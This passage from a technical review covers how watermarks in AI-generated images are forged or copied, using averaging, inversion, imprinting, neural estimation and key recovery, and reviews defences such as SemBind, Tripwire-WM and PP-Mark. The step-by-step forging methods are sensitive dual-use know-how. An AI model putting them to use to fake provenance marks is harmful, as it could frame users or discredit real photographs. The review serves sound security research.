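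The detector's threshold was lenient, allowing false alarms on 5% of unmarked pictures, 50,000 times the one-in-a-million rate. If the bits read from an unmarked picture are fair coin flips, the stricter rate requires 30 correct bits out of 32, or 94%. Forged DWT-DCT marks averaged 85% to 89%, so a typical one would fail, but so would a typical genuine one, at 82% to 85%. The forgeries scored higher because the team had trained on pictures whose marks read perfectly. Forged RivaGAN marks averaged 90% to 99%, with some averages below the stricter threshold and others above it. Forged HiDDeN and Stable Signature marks averaged 96% or more and would usually pass the stricter test.

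WMCopier failed on Tree-Ring, where the detector accepted no more forgeries than chance would produce. Imprinting and averaging both forge Tree-Ring, so this failure is a limit of WMCopier rather than a strength of the scheme, although Dong and colleagues count it in favour of latent-noise watermarks.

### Amazon's detector

Amazon watermarked the output of its Titan image generator and let customers check images for the watermark, so Dong and colleagues could test their forgeries on a commercial system. Amazon's detector accepted 99% to 100% of them, depending on the set of cover images, usually with its highest confidence rating. It accepted 28% to 42% of the forgeries made by averaging, with a lower confidence rating.

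The researchers reported this to Amazon and worked with it on a fix. In a statement included in the paper, Amazon says that on 28 March 2025 it released an update that "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and a second generator, Nova Canvas, without loss of accuracy. Amazon doesn't explain in the statement what changed. The paper gives no success rate against the updated system, so the near-perfect figures describe the watermark before the update.

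### Varying the message

Averaging and WMCopier both depend on many pictures that carry the same mark, so one possible defence is to vary the mark. Yang, Ci and colleagues found that mixing three Tree-Ring patterns in the attacker's collection made removal by averaging much less effective, though averaging still did some damage. Dong and colleagues tested a defence against forgery in which the provider picks a message at random from a pool for each picture, and the detector accepts any message in the pool. With 10 messages, 79% to 97% of forgeries still passed. With 100 messages, the share fell to between 73% and 78%, but it rose to 93% or more when the attacker collected 20,000 pictures, at an estimated cost of $800.

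The recovery to 93% may be mostly due to chance, because a pool of 100 messages gives every picture 100 chances to match. With 32-bit messages and the threshold meant for a single message, about 92% of unmarked pictures would match at least one message by luck. Their best match would average 72% of the bits, the same as the forgeries' average. Dong and colleagues do not say how long the messages were in this test or whether they raised the threshold to allow for the pool. With 32 bits, keeping false alarms below 5% would require 26 matching bits, or 81%, and most of these forgeries would fail. The defence may therefore be stronger than the paper suggests, but only if the provider raises its threshold.

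Giving each user a separate message protects users better than giving them all the same one. An attacker can still collect thousands of pictures from their own account, but the mark they learn is their own, so a forgery made with it identifies them. The forged mark would still make a real photograph look AI-generated. To frame someone else, the attacker would need thousands of pictures that person generated, or an attack that needs only one picture.

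### Copying from one picture

Copying a watermark from a single picture is an old idea. In *The Watermark Copy Attack* (2000), Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel ran a marked picture through a noise filter, subtracted the result from the marked picture to estimate the mark, and added that estimate to another picture. They needed neither the key nor knowledge of the scheme. The weak point is the filter, which also removes the picture's own fine detail.

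Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, replace the filter with a neural network. The team, mostly at Meta, took ordinary photographs and spoiled a copy of each with artificial waves, lines or noise. The network R gives each picture a score, and training teaches it to score the clean version x⁺ above the spoiled version x⁻ by minimising

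−log σ(R(x⁺) − R(x⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network never sees a real watermark. To attack a marked picture, the software changes its pixels in whatever way raises the score, which tends to strip out the mark. The difference between the marked picture and the cleaned one is the estimated mark, and the attacker adds it to the cover image.

The network performed less well when trained on real watermarks instead of artificial patterns, because real watermarks are less varied and the network overfitted to them. It also needed training on pictures that the team had altered to fool it. Without these pictures, bit accuracy on Video Seal, Meta's own watermark, dropped from 83% to 49%.

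The table compares the attack with averaging on four post-hoc schemes. The last column gives the accuracy needed for a one-in-a-million false positive rate, again treating unmarked bits as coin flips.

| Scheme | Message length | Averaging 100 pictures | Souček and colleagues, one picture | Needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 32 bits | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| MBRS | 256 bits | 91% | 83% | 65% |
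| Video Seal | 256 bits | 59% | 83% | 65% |
| TrustMark | 100 bits | 61% | 61% | 74% |

Only TrustMark, Adobe's watermark, resisted copying. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so simple averaging is enough to copy it. Averaging fails on Video Seal, which adapts its mark to each picture. But Souček and colleagues found that Video Seal's decoder barely uses the picture when reading the mark, so it accepts a mark made for a different picture. They suspect that TrustMark resists because both its encoder and its decoder depend on the picture. They recommend training decoders to reject marks copied from other pictures, which is a form of content binding.

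### What a perfect copy achieves

TrustMark's resistance does not seem to come only from its mark being hard to estimate. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft's watermark, tested an attacker who can run the marking software and so get the mark exactly. Xu and colleagues added the exact mark to an unrelated picture. The InvisMark decoder read 97.6% of the bits correctly, but the TrustMark decoder read only 67.0%. The 61% reached by estimating TrustMark's mark from a single marked picture is therefore already close to the limit, and a better estimate would help a forger little.

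Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, repeated the exact-copy test and found, as earlier tests had, that TrustMark leaked a little. Their result for Video Seal was different. A transplanted mark carried less than one bit of usable information out of 256, which corresponds to a bit accuracy of about 53%, whereas Souček and colleagues had reached 83% with only an estimate of the mark. Gesny and Giboulot corrected the decoder's output for its built-in bias towards certain bits, and they compared schemes with the marks scaled to the same faint strength. Either difference might explain the gap, but nobody has tested this. The evidence on TrustMark is consistent across three teams, but Video Seal's resistance to copying remains an open question.

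### Recovering the secret

A copied mark carries only the message that the forger found, usually with errors, and some decoders reject it on a new picture. A forger who holds the secret that the provider uses to write marks has none of these problems. They can read the message in any picture a victim has posted, then write it into any other picture as cleanly as the provider would. Training the decoder to reject transplanted marks doesn't help, because the forger makes a new mark for each picture. Replacing the secret helps only partly, because the detector must still accept marks made with the old one to recognise pictures already in circulation, and the forger can keep making them.

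Security engineers normally assume that software will leak, so they put the secret in a separate key. Gesny and Giboulot argue that current neural post-hoc schemes have no such secret, so anyone with a copy of the encoder can write any message. Their earlier paper, *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026), concludes that copying becomes trivial once the detector's software is public, not just a website that returns its answers, though its experiments measured removal rather than copying. Hiding only the decoder's last step, a weighted sum that turns the network's output into bits, is not enough, because an attacker with the rest of the software can mark some pictures with known messages and solve linear equations for the weights.

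Gesny and Giboulot therefore designed a keyed scheme called SNW and asked how an attacker might recover the key. The decoder turns each picture into a list of L numbers, which is a point in L-dimensional space. The key is a set of M secret directions in that space, and the message determines how far the point lies along each of them. Messages differ between pictures, so the points from many marked pictures can spread out more along the secret directions than along the others. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which points spread most, would then expose the part of the space that the key uses.

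The spread along a secret direction (λ₁) and along any other direction (λ₂) is

λ₁ = ρ²α²/M + (1 − ρ²)/L

λ₂ = ρ²(1 − α²)/(L − M) + (1 − ρ²)/L

where α² is the share of the mark's energy that carries the message and ρ measures how accurately the decoder recovers the point. If all the energy carries the message (α = 1), the other directions contain only decoding noise and the secret ones stand out. The provider can hide them by putting random filler in the other directions. When α² = M/L the two spreads are equal, the cloud is round, and PCA finds nothing. With 256 secret directions out of 768, this leaves only a third of the energy for the message. SNW avoids the waste by using all 768 dimensions for the message, so that no direction stands out and no filler is needed.

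The proof covers attacks that look only at how widely the points spread. An attacker might still succeed by looking for finer structure, such as the clustering that arises when each message bit takes only two values.

### The claim about SynthID

In April 2026, The Verge reported a claim that someone had worked out SynthID's mark and could insert it into other images (*Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). Google denied the claim.

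The research gives no strong reason to believe either side. SynthID belongs to the same family of neural post-hoc schemes as those that Souček and colleagues copied, but so does TrustMark, which resisted copying. Gesny and Giboulot note that among the papers they cite on modern schemes, only Google's paper on SynthID-Image discusses security at all. This shows that Google considered such attacks, but not that it stopped them. Dong and colleagues left SynthID out of their experiments because they had no access to Google's detector. Since Google opened its portal in October 2026, outsiders can test such a claim directly by checking whether the detector reports a mark in a photograph known never to have passed through an AI tool.

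## Telling a forged watermark from a genuine one

Hiding a latent-noise watermark better does not stop forgers. Cryptographers have designed marks for these schemes that nobody can find without the key, which is about as well hidden as a mark can be, but a forger with one marked picture can still copy them.

### Undetectable watermarks

Cryptographers call such marks undetectable, although the provider can still detect them with the key. PRC, short for pseudorandom code, turns a short message into a long string of plus and minus signs for the values in the starting noise. The signs look random to anyone without the key, but they follow rules that the key describes. The detector uses these rules to find the code and correct damaged signs. Gaussian Shading++ puts such a code in half of the noise to carry the number needed to decrypt the other half.

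Averaging reveals nothing here because the signs are new for every picture. But an attacker who inverts a picture copies all its signs without knowing the rules, and the detector's error correction then repairs the copying mistakes. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked both schemes on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the provider's own model as the proxy. The detector accepted 92% to 97% of reprompted forgeries and at least 99% of imprinted ones.

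### Traces of a mismatched model

An attacker who lacks the provider's model copies the noise less accurately. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts a lower limit on the error:

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

Here D_min is the smallest average squared error the attacker can reach, R is the information they extract about the noise, and σ² is the variance of the noise. D_irr measures how differently the two models represent the same picture, and I_pen is the information lost to this mismatch. As R grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but D_irr remains, so neither a longer search nor more computing power can remove it. An earlier workshop paper, *On Forging Semantic Watermarks in Diffusion Models*, reached the same conclusion.

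The proof treats inversion as lossy compression, which is only an approximation, but measurements support its conclusion. With Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the average squared error was 0.43 when SDXL inverted its own pictures and 1.24 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 inverted them. Two unrelated noise arrays would give an error of 2.

A forger can succeed despite an error of 1.24. If the copied numbers are as spread out as the originals, about 62% of them still have the right sign, and Gaussian Shading's majority vote then recovers about 98% of the message. The theorem limits how accurate a copy can be, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because a detector built to tolerate damage also accepts inaccurate copies.

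Wang and colleagues found that PRC and Gaussian Shading++ stop working when roughly 36% to 39% of the signs are wrong, whereas Gaussian Shading still works at 45%. This lower tolerance probably explains why the ICML paper found PRC much harder to forge with a dissimilar model. It also makes detection fail sooner on genuine images that have been badly compressed.

### Detectors that look for the drift

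Even when a forgery passes, the leftover error might reveal it. The ICML paper proposes two tests that compare the noise recovered from a picture with the original watermarked noise. G-Cos measures the angle between the two noise arrays as a whole. L-SPD divides them into small patches, compares how the numbers within each patch vary together, and averages the five largest differences.

G-Cos separated forgeries from genuine pictures almost perfectly when the proxy model differed from the target model. Its AUC, the chance that a random genuine picture scores better than a random forgery, was usually 1.000. When the two models were identical, its AUC was 0.92 to 0.98, and the AUC of L-SPD fell as low as 0.80.

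A provider has to pick one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee good results at that threshold. Wang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to pass 99.5% of unaltered genuine pictures and gave the forger the provider's own model. With prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, G-Cos flagged 20% to 24% of reprompted forgeries and L-SPD flagged 14% to 21%. G-Cos flagged only 2% to 3% of imprinted forgeries, and L-SPD flagged none. G-Cos also flagged 97% to 98% of genuine pictures that the team had blurred.

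Imprinting works by reducing the distance between the forgery's noise and the reference's, which is nearly what G-Cos measures. A blurred original can therefore be further from the reference than a good forgery, and then no threshold on that distance can classify both correctly. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the proxy, G-Cos flagged 66% to 71% of reprompted forgeries, as the theory predicts, but it still raised false alarms on blurred originals.

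In *PGID*, Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) try to undo the forgery rather than measure it. Their software adds a little noise to the suspect picture's latent, steering it slightly away from the path of ordinary inversion. It then removes noise for more steps than it added it, and repeats this in progressively longer cycles. This should remove the small changes made by imprinting, as it would any other noise, while a genuine mark should survive. In their tests on MS-COCO photographs, the share of imprinted forgeries that passed fell from nearly all to at most 9%, while 93% to 100% of genuine marks survived.

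Duong and colleagues tested the method only on imprinting. A reprompted forgery is an ordinary output of a diffusion model, so it has no added changes for the method to remove, and Wang and colleagues found that the method flagged only 19% to 40% of these forgeries. It also flagged just 2% to 19% of imprinted forgeries, far fewer than in the original tests, probably because Wang and colleagues chose a much gentler setting to spare genuine marks. Even at that setting, it flagged 57% to 83% of blurred genuine pictures as forged. A stronger setting would probably catch more imprinted forgeries but also cause more false alarms. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to tune the method for each scheme and model.

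### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

A forged watermark sits on a picture whose content differs from that of the picture it came from. SemBind, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, uses this difference. The provider trains a private network that turns any picture into a string of bits, so that pictures from the same prompt get similar strings and pictures from different prompts get strings that differ in about half their bits. Before releasing a picture, the provider generates an unmarked one from the same prompt and computes its string. The provider then spreads the string over the starting noise in a secret order and flips the sign of each noise value that receives a 1.

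The detector recomputes the string from the picture it is checking and flips the signs back. If the picture shows what the prompt described, nearly all the signs return to their original values. If someone has moved the mark to unrelated content, about half of the covered signs are wrong.

How well this works depends on how many signs the string covers. Zhang and colleagues covered all the signs for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which makes a forgery's signs random, and the detector accepted at most 10% of imprinted forgeries. For PRC and Gaussian Shading++, they covered only half the signs to preserve robustness. A mismatch then spoils only a quarter of all signs, which those schemes can often repair. With the provider's own model as the proxy, the detector accepted 25% to 27% of imprinted forgeries for PRC and 49% to 59% for Gaussian Shading++ after 150 steps.

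Wang and colleagues reached similar results for imprinting, with up to 55% of forgeries accepted. SemBind also accepted up to 46% of reprompted forgeries on MS-COCO captions and 61% on prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. When the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5, it accepted at most 20% of either kind. Half coverage still made some genuine pictures harder to recognise. In the worst case, the share of blurred PRC pictures that the detector recognised fell from 84% to 60%.

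*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties the watermark to a secret matrix instead of the image's content. During the later steps of generation, the provider adjusts the latent so that multiplying it by the matrix gives a fixed result. The detector imposes a matching constraint during inversion, which outsiders cannot do. This cut the success rate of reprompting from 100% to 28%. The paper's percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 32 forgeries, and if that was the sample size, the true success rate under CSGuard could be anywhere from about 14% to 47%. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is vulnerable when the attacker has the same model as the provider.

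### Tripwire-WM: a summary hidden in the sizes

PRC and Gaussian Shading++ use only the signs of the numbers in the starting noise and leave their sizes random. Wang and colleagues' proposed system, Tripwire-WM, uses the sizes to record what the picture is supposed to show.

The provider first writes a serial number into the signs of the noise values. It then uses this number and the secret key to generate a reference size for the value at every position. It makes a draft picture from these signs and sizes, and a private network reduces the draft to a 128-bit summary. An error-correcting code spreads the summary over all 16,384 positions, and a random-looking mask scrambles the result.

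Each position now holds one bit. For a 0, the provider keeps the reference size. For a 1, it swaps the size for its mirror image in the bell curve:

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

F(a) is the share of sizes smaller than a. A size larger than 90% of the others, about 1.64, becomes one larger than only 10%, about 0.13, and vice versa. Swapping random sizes this way leaves their overall distribution unchanged, so the noise stays as hard to distinguish from ordinary noise as before. The provider generates the final picture from the altered noise. This picture differs from the draft, but both come from the same prompt, and the provider has trained the network to give such pictures similar summaries.

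To check a picture, the detector inverts it to recover the noise and reads the serial number from the signs of the noise values. It regenerates the reference sizes, works out which ones the provider swapped, and decodes the summary from those swaps. It then makes its own summary of the picture and compares the two. A forger who copies the noise also copies the old summary, which describes the original picture rather than the forged one.

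| Verdict | What the detector found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | A mark, and a summary that fits the picture | Accepted |
| Unwatermarked | No mark | Rejected |
| Unverified | A mark, but a summary too damaged to read | Rejected |
| Forged | A mark, but a summary of something else, or sizes that the provider did not write | Rejected and reported |

The next table shows the shares of images each defence accepted when the forger had the provider's own model and the prompts came from MS-COCO. Each range covers the results for PRC and Gaussian Shading++.

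| Defence | Reprompted forgeries | Imprinted forgeries | Unaltered genuine pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–97% | 99–100% | 100% |
| G-Cos | 73–76% | 97–98% | 99–100% |
| L-SPD | 75–83% | 100% | 100% |
| PGID | 55–78% | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| SemBind | 17–46% | 17–55% | 100% |
| Tripwire-WM | 1.4–1.8% | 0% | 99.0–99.6% |

Tripwire-WM accepted no imprinted forgeries in any of the main tests, including those with other prompts and with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the proxy. It flagged at most 1% of blurred, compressed or otherwise altered genuine pictures as forged. It requires a second round of generation, which raised the time per picture from three seconds to six.

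Reprompting succeeded more often on prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, where Tripwire-WM accepted 11% to 13% of forgeries made with the provider's model. Most of the accepted forgeries had new prompts close to the original ones. For the most similar 10% of prompt pairs, it accepted 24% to 27% of forgeries.

### Why report a forgery

When SemBind rejects a forgery, it finds no watermark, just as it would in an unmarked photograph, so the provider doesn't learn that someone is attacking its mark. A detector that reports the forgery lets the provider investigate, change its keys or warn the platforms where the picture is spreading. In Tripwire-WM, the serial number also identifies the generated image whose mark the forger copied, which could help clear a user the forger is trying to frame.

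Reports would also give providers some idea of how common forgery is, which they need to judge how far to trust a positive result. They would count only forgeries that someone submitted and the detector caught. On MS-COCO, Tripwire-WM flagged 94% of the reprompted forgeries and every imprinted one. A "Forged" verdict doesn't prove that a picture is real, since reprompted forgeries are also AI-made.

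A forger who knows the design may try to avoid being reported by keeping the signs and scrambling the sizes to make the summary unreadable. Wang and colleagues added a check for sizes that the provider didn't write. In the worst variant they tested, the detector still labeled 13.6% of forgeries "Unverified", meaning it rejected them without reporting them to the provider. None of the variants raised the share of forgeries that the detector accepted.

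### What Tripwire-WM depends on

The network that produces the summaries has to stay secret, but unlike the key, its secrecy has no mathematical guarantee. The network builds on three publicly available image-recognition models, and an attacker who knows which ones can alter a forgery until the models' outputs for it resemble those for the reference picture. In tests of this attack, the detector accepted 60% of forgeries, and 83% when the attacker had the network itself. An attacker who guessed only one of the three models succeeded at most 9% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that lightly regenerating a suspect picture and summarising it again exposed all these altered forgeries, but attackers have beaten similar defences elsewhere.

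Wang and colleagues also assume that forgers cannot query the detector. That assumption is hard to maintain for public detectors such as Google's SynthID portal. Hiding the "Forged" verdict from the public would give forgers less information, but they could still test their attempts. Wang and colleagues say a public version would have to limit queries.

A more basic weakness is that the summary is coarse. It distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that shows the same kind of scene with a different person would pass. This matters most for real photographs, because someone who wants to discredit a photograph of a politician at a lectern can look for a watermarked AI picture of a similar scene and copy its watermark. The imprinting tests used ordinary photographs that the team had apparently not matched to the reference pictures, so the 0% figure doesn't cover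 this case.

### Checks that anyone can run

All these defences rely on secrets, so the public has to trust whoever runs the detector. Publishing the detector would make forgery easy. In *PP-Mark*, Ko and Kim (2026) gave an attacker full access to the detectors of six existing schemes, and the attacker forged a mark in every trial. Forging a TrustMark watermark took only two or three steps on average, although TrustMark had resisted copying well.

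One proposed system adds a cryptographic receipt to a latent-noise watermark. The provider derives the watermark pattern from the prompt, the random seed, the model and a secret key, and publishes a value that commits it to that pattern without revealing the key. The receipt is a zero-knowledge proof that someone with the key derived the recorded noise values correctly. It doesn't reveal the secrets used in the derivation, and it is valid only for one exact set of pixels.

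Anyone can then check a picture in two modes. "Score" mode checks only for the pattern, while "accept" mode also requires a valid receipt. The attacker, with full access to the software, passed score mode in 76% of trials and accept mode in none.

Ko and Kim also repeated the imprinting attack with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both target and proxy. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of forged Tree-Ring marks and all forged Gaussian Shading marks, which confirms the earlier results. In a related test, PP-Mark's score mode accepted at most 1% of forgeries, but the reference pictures carried Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading marks, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker can copy PP-Mark's own pattern. Since that pattern is in the starting noise, a copy might well pass score mode.

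In accept mode, a genuine picture fails the check if a website has recompressed it, because its pixels have changed and the receipt no longer matches. Only score mode then remains. The strong guarantee therefore covers only copies with unchanged pixels. Ko and Kim acknowledge that for these copies, an ordinary digital signature on the picture is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer. The receipt adds evidence that the provider followed the watermarking procedure.

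Signed metadata such as C2PA carries a signature that anyone can check without a secret but that a forger cannot produce without the provider's key. But Wang and colleagues point out that the metadata disappears when someone re-encodes the file. A provider that confirmed only marks with a matching signature would therefore reject many genuine pictures that had passed through social media. Putting the signature inside the watermark doesn't prevent forgery, because a signature that covers only the watermark's message, as in Gaussian Shading++, can be copied along with that message to another picture.

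### Post-hoc watermarks and older pictures

Apart from signed metadata, these defences do little for post-hoc watermarks such as SynthID. G-Cos, L-SPD, PGID, SemBind, CSGuard, Tripwire-WM and PP-Mark all work with a pattern in the starting noise, which a post-hoc mark doesn't have. The closest equivalent for a post-hoc mark is a decoder that can read the mark only in the picture it was made for. TrustMark's partial resistance to copying suggests this is possible, though it offers no protection once an attacker has the decoder.

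Defences built into the watermark also come too late for pictures that providers have already released, whose older marks a forger can still copy.
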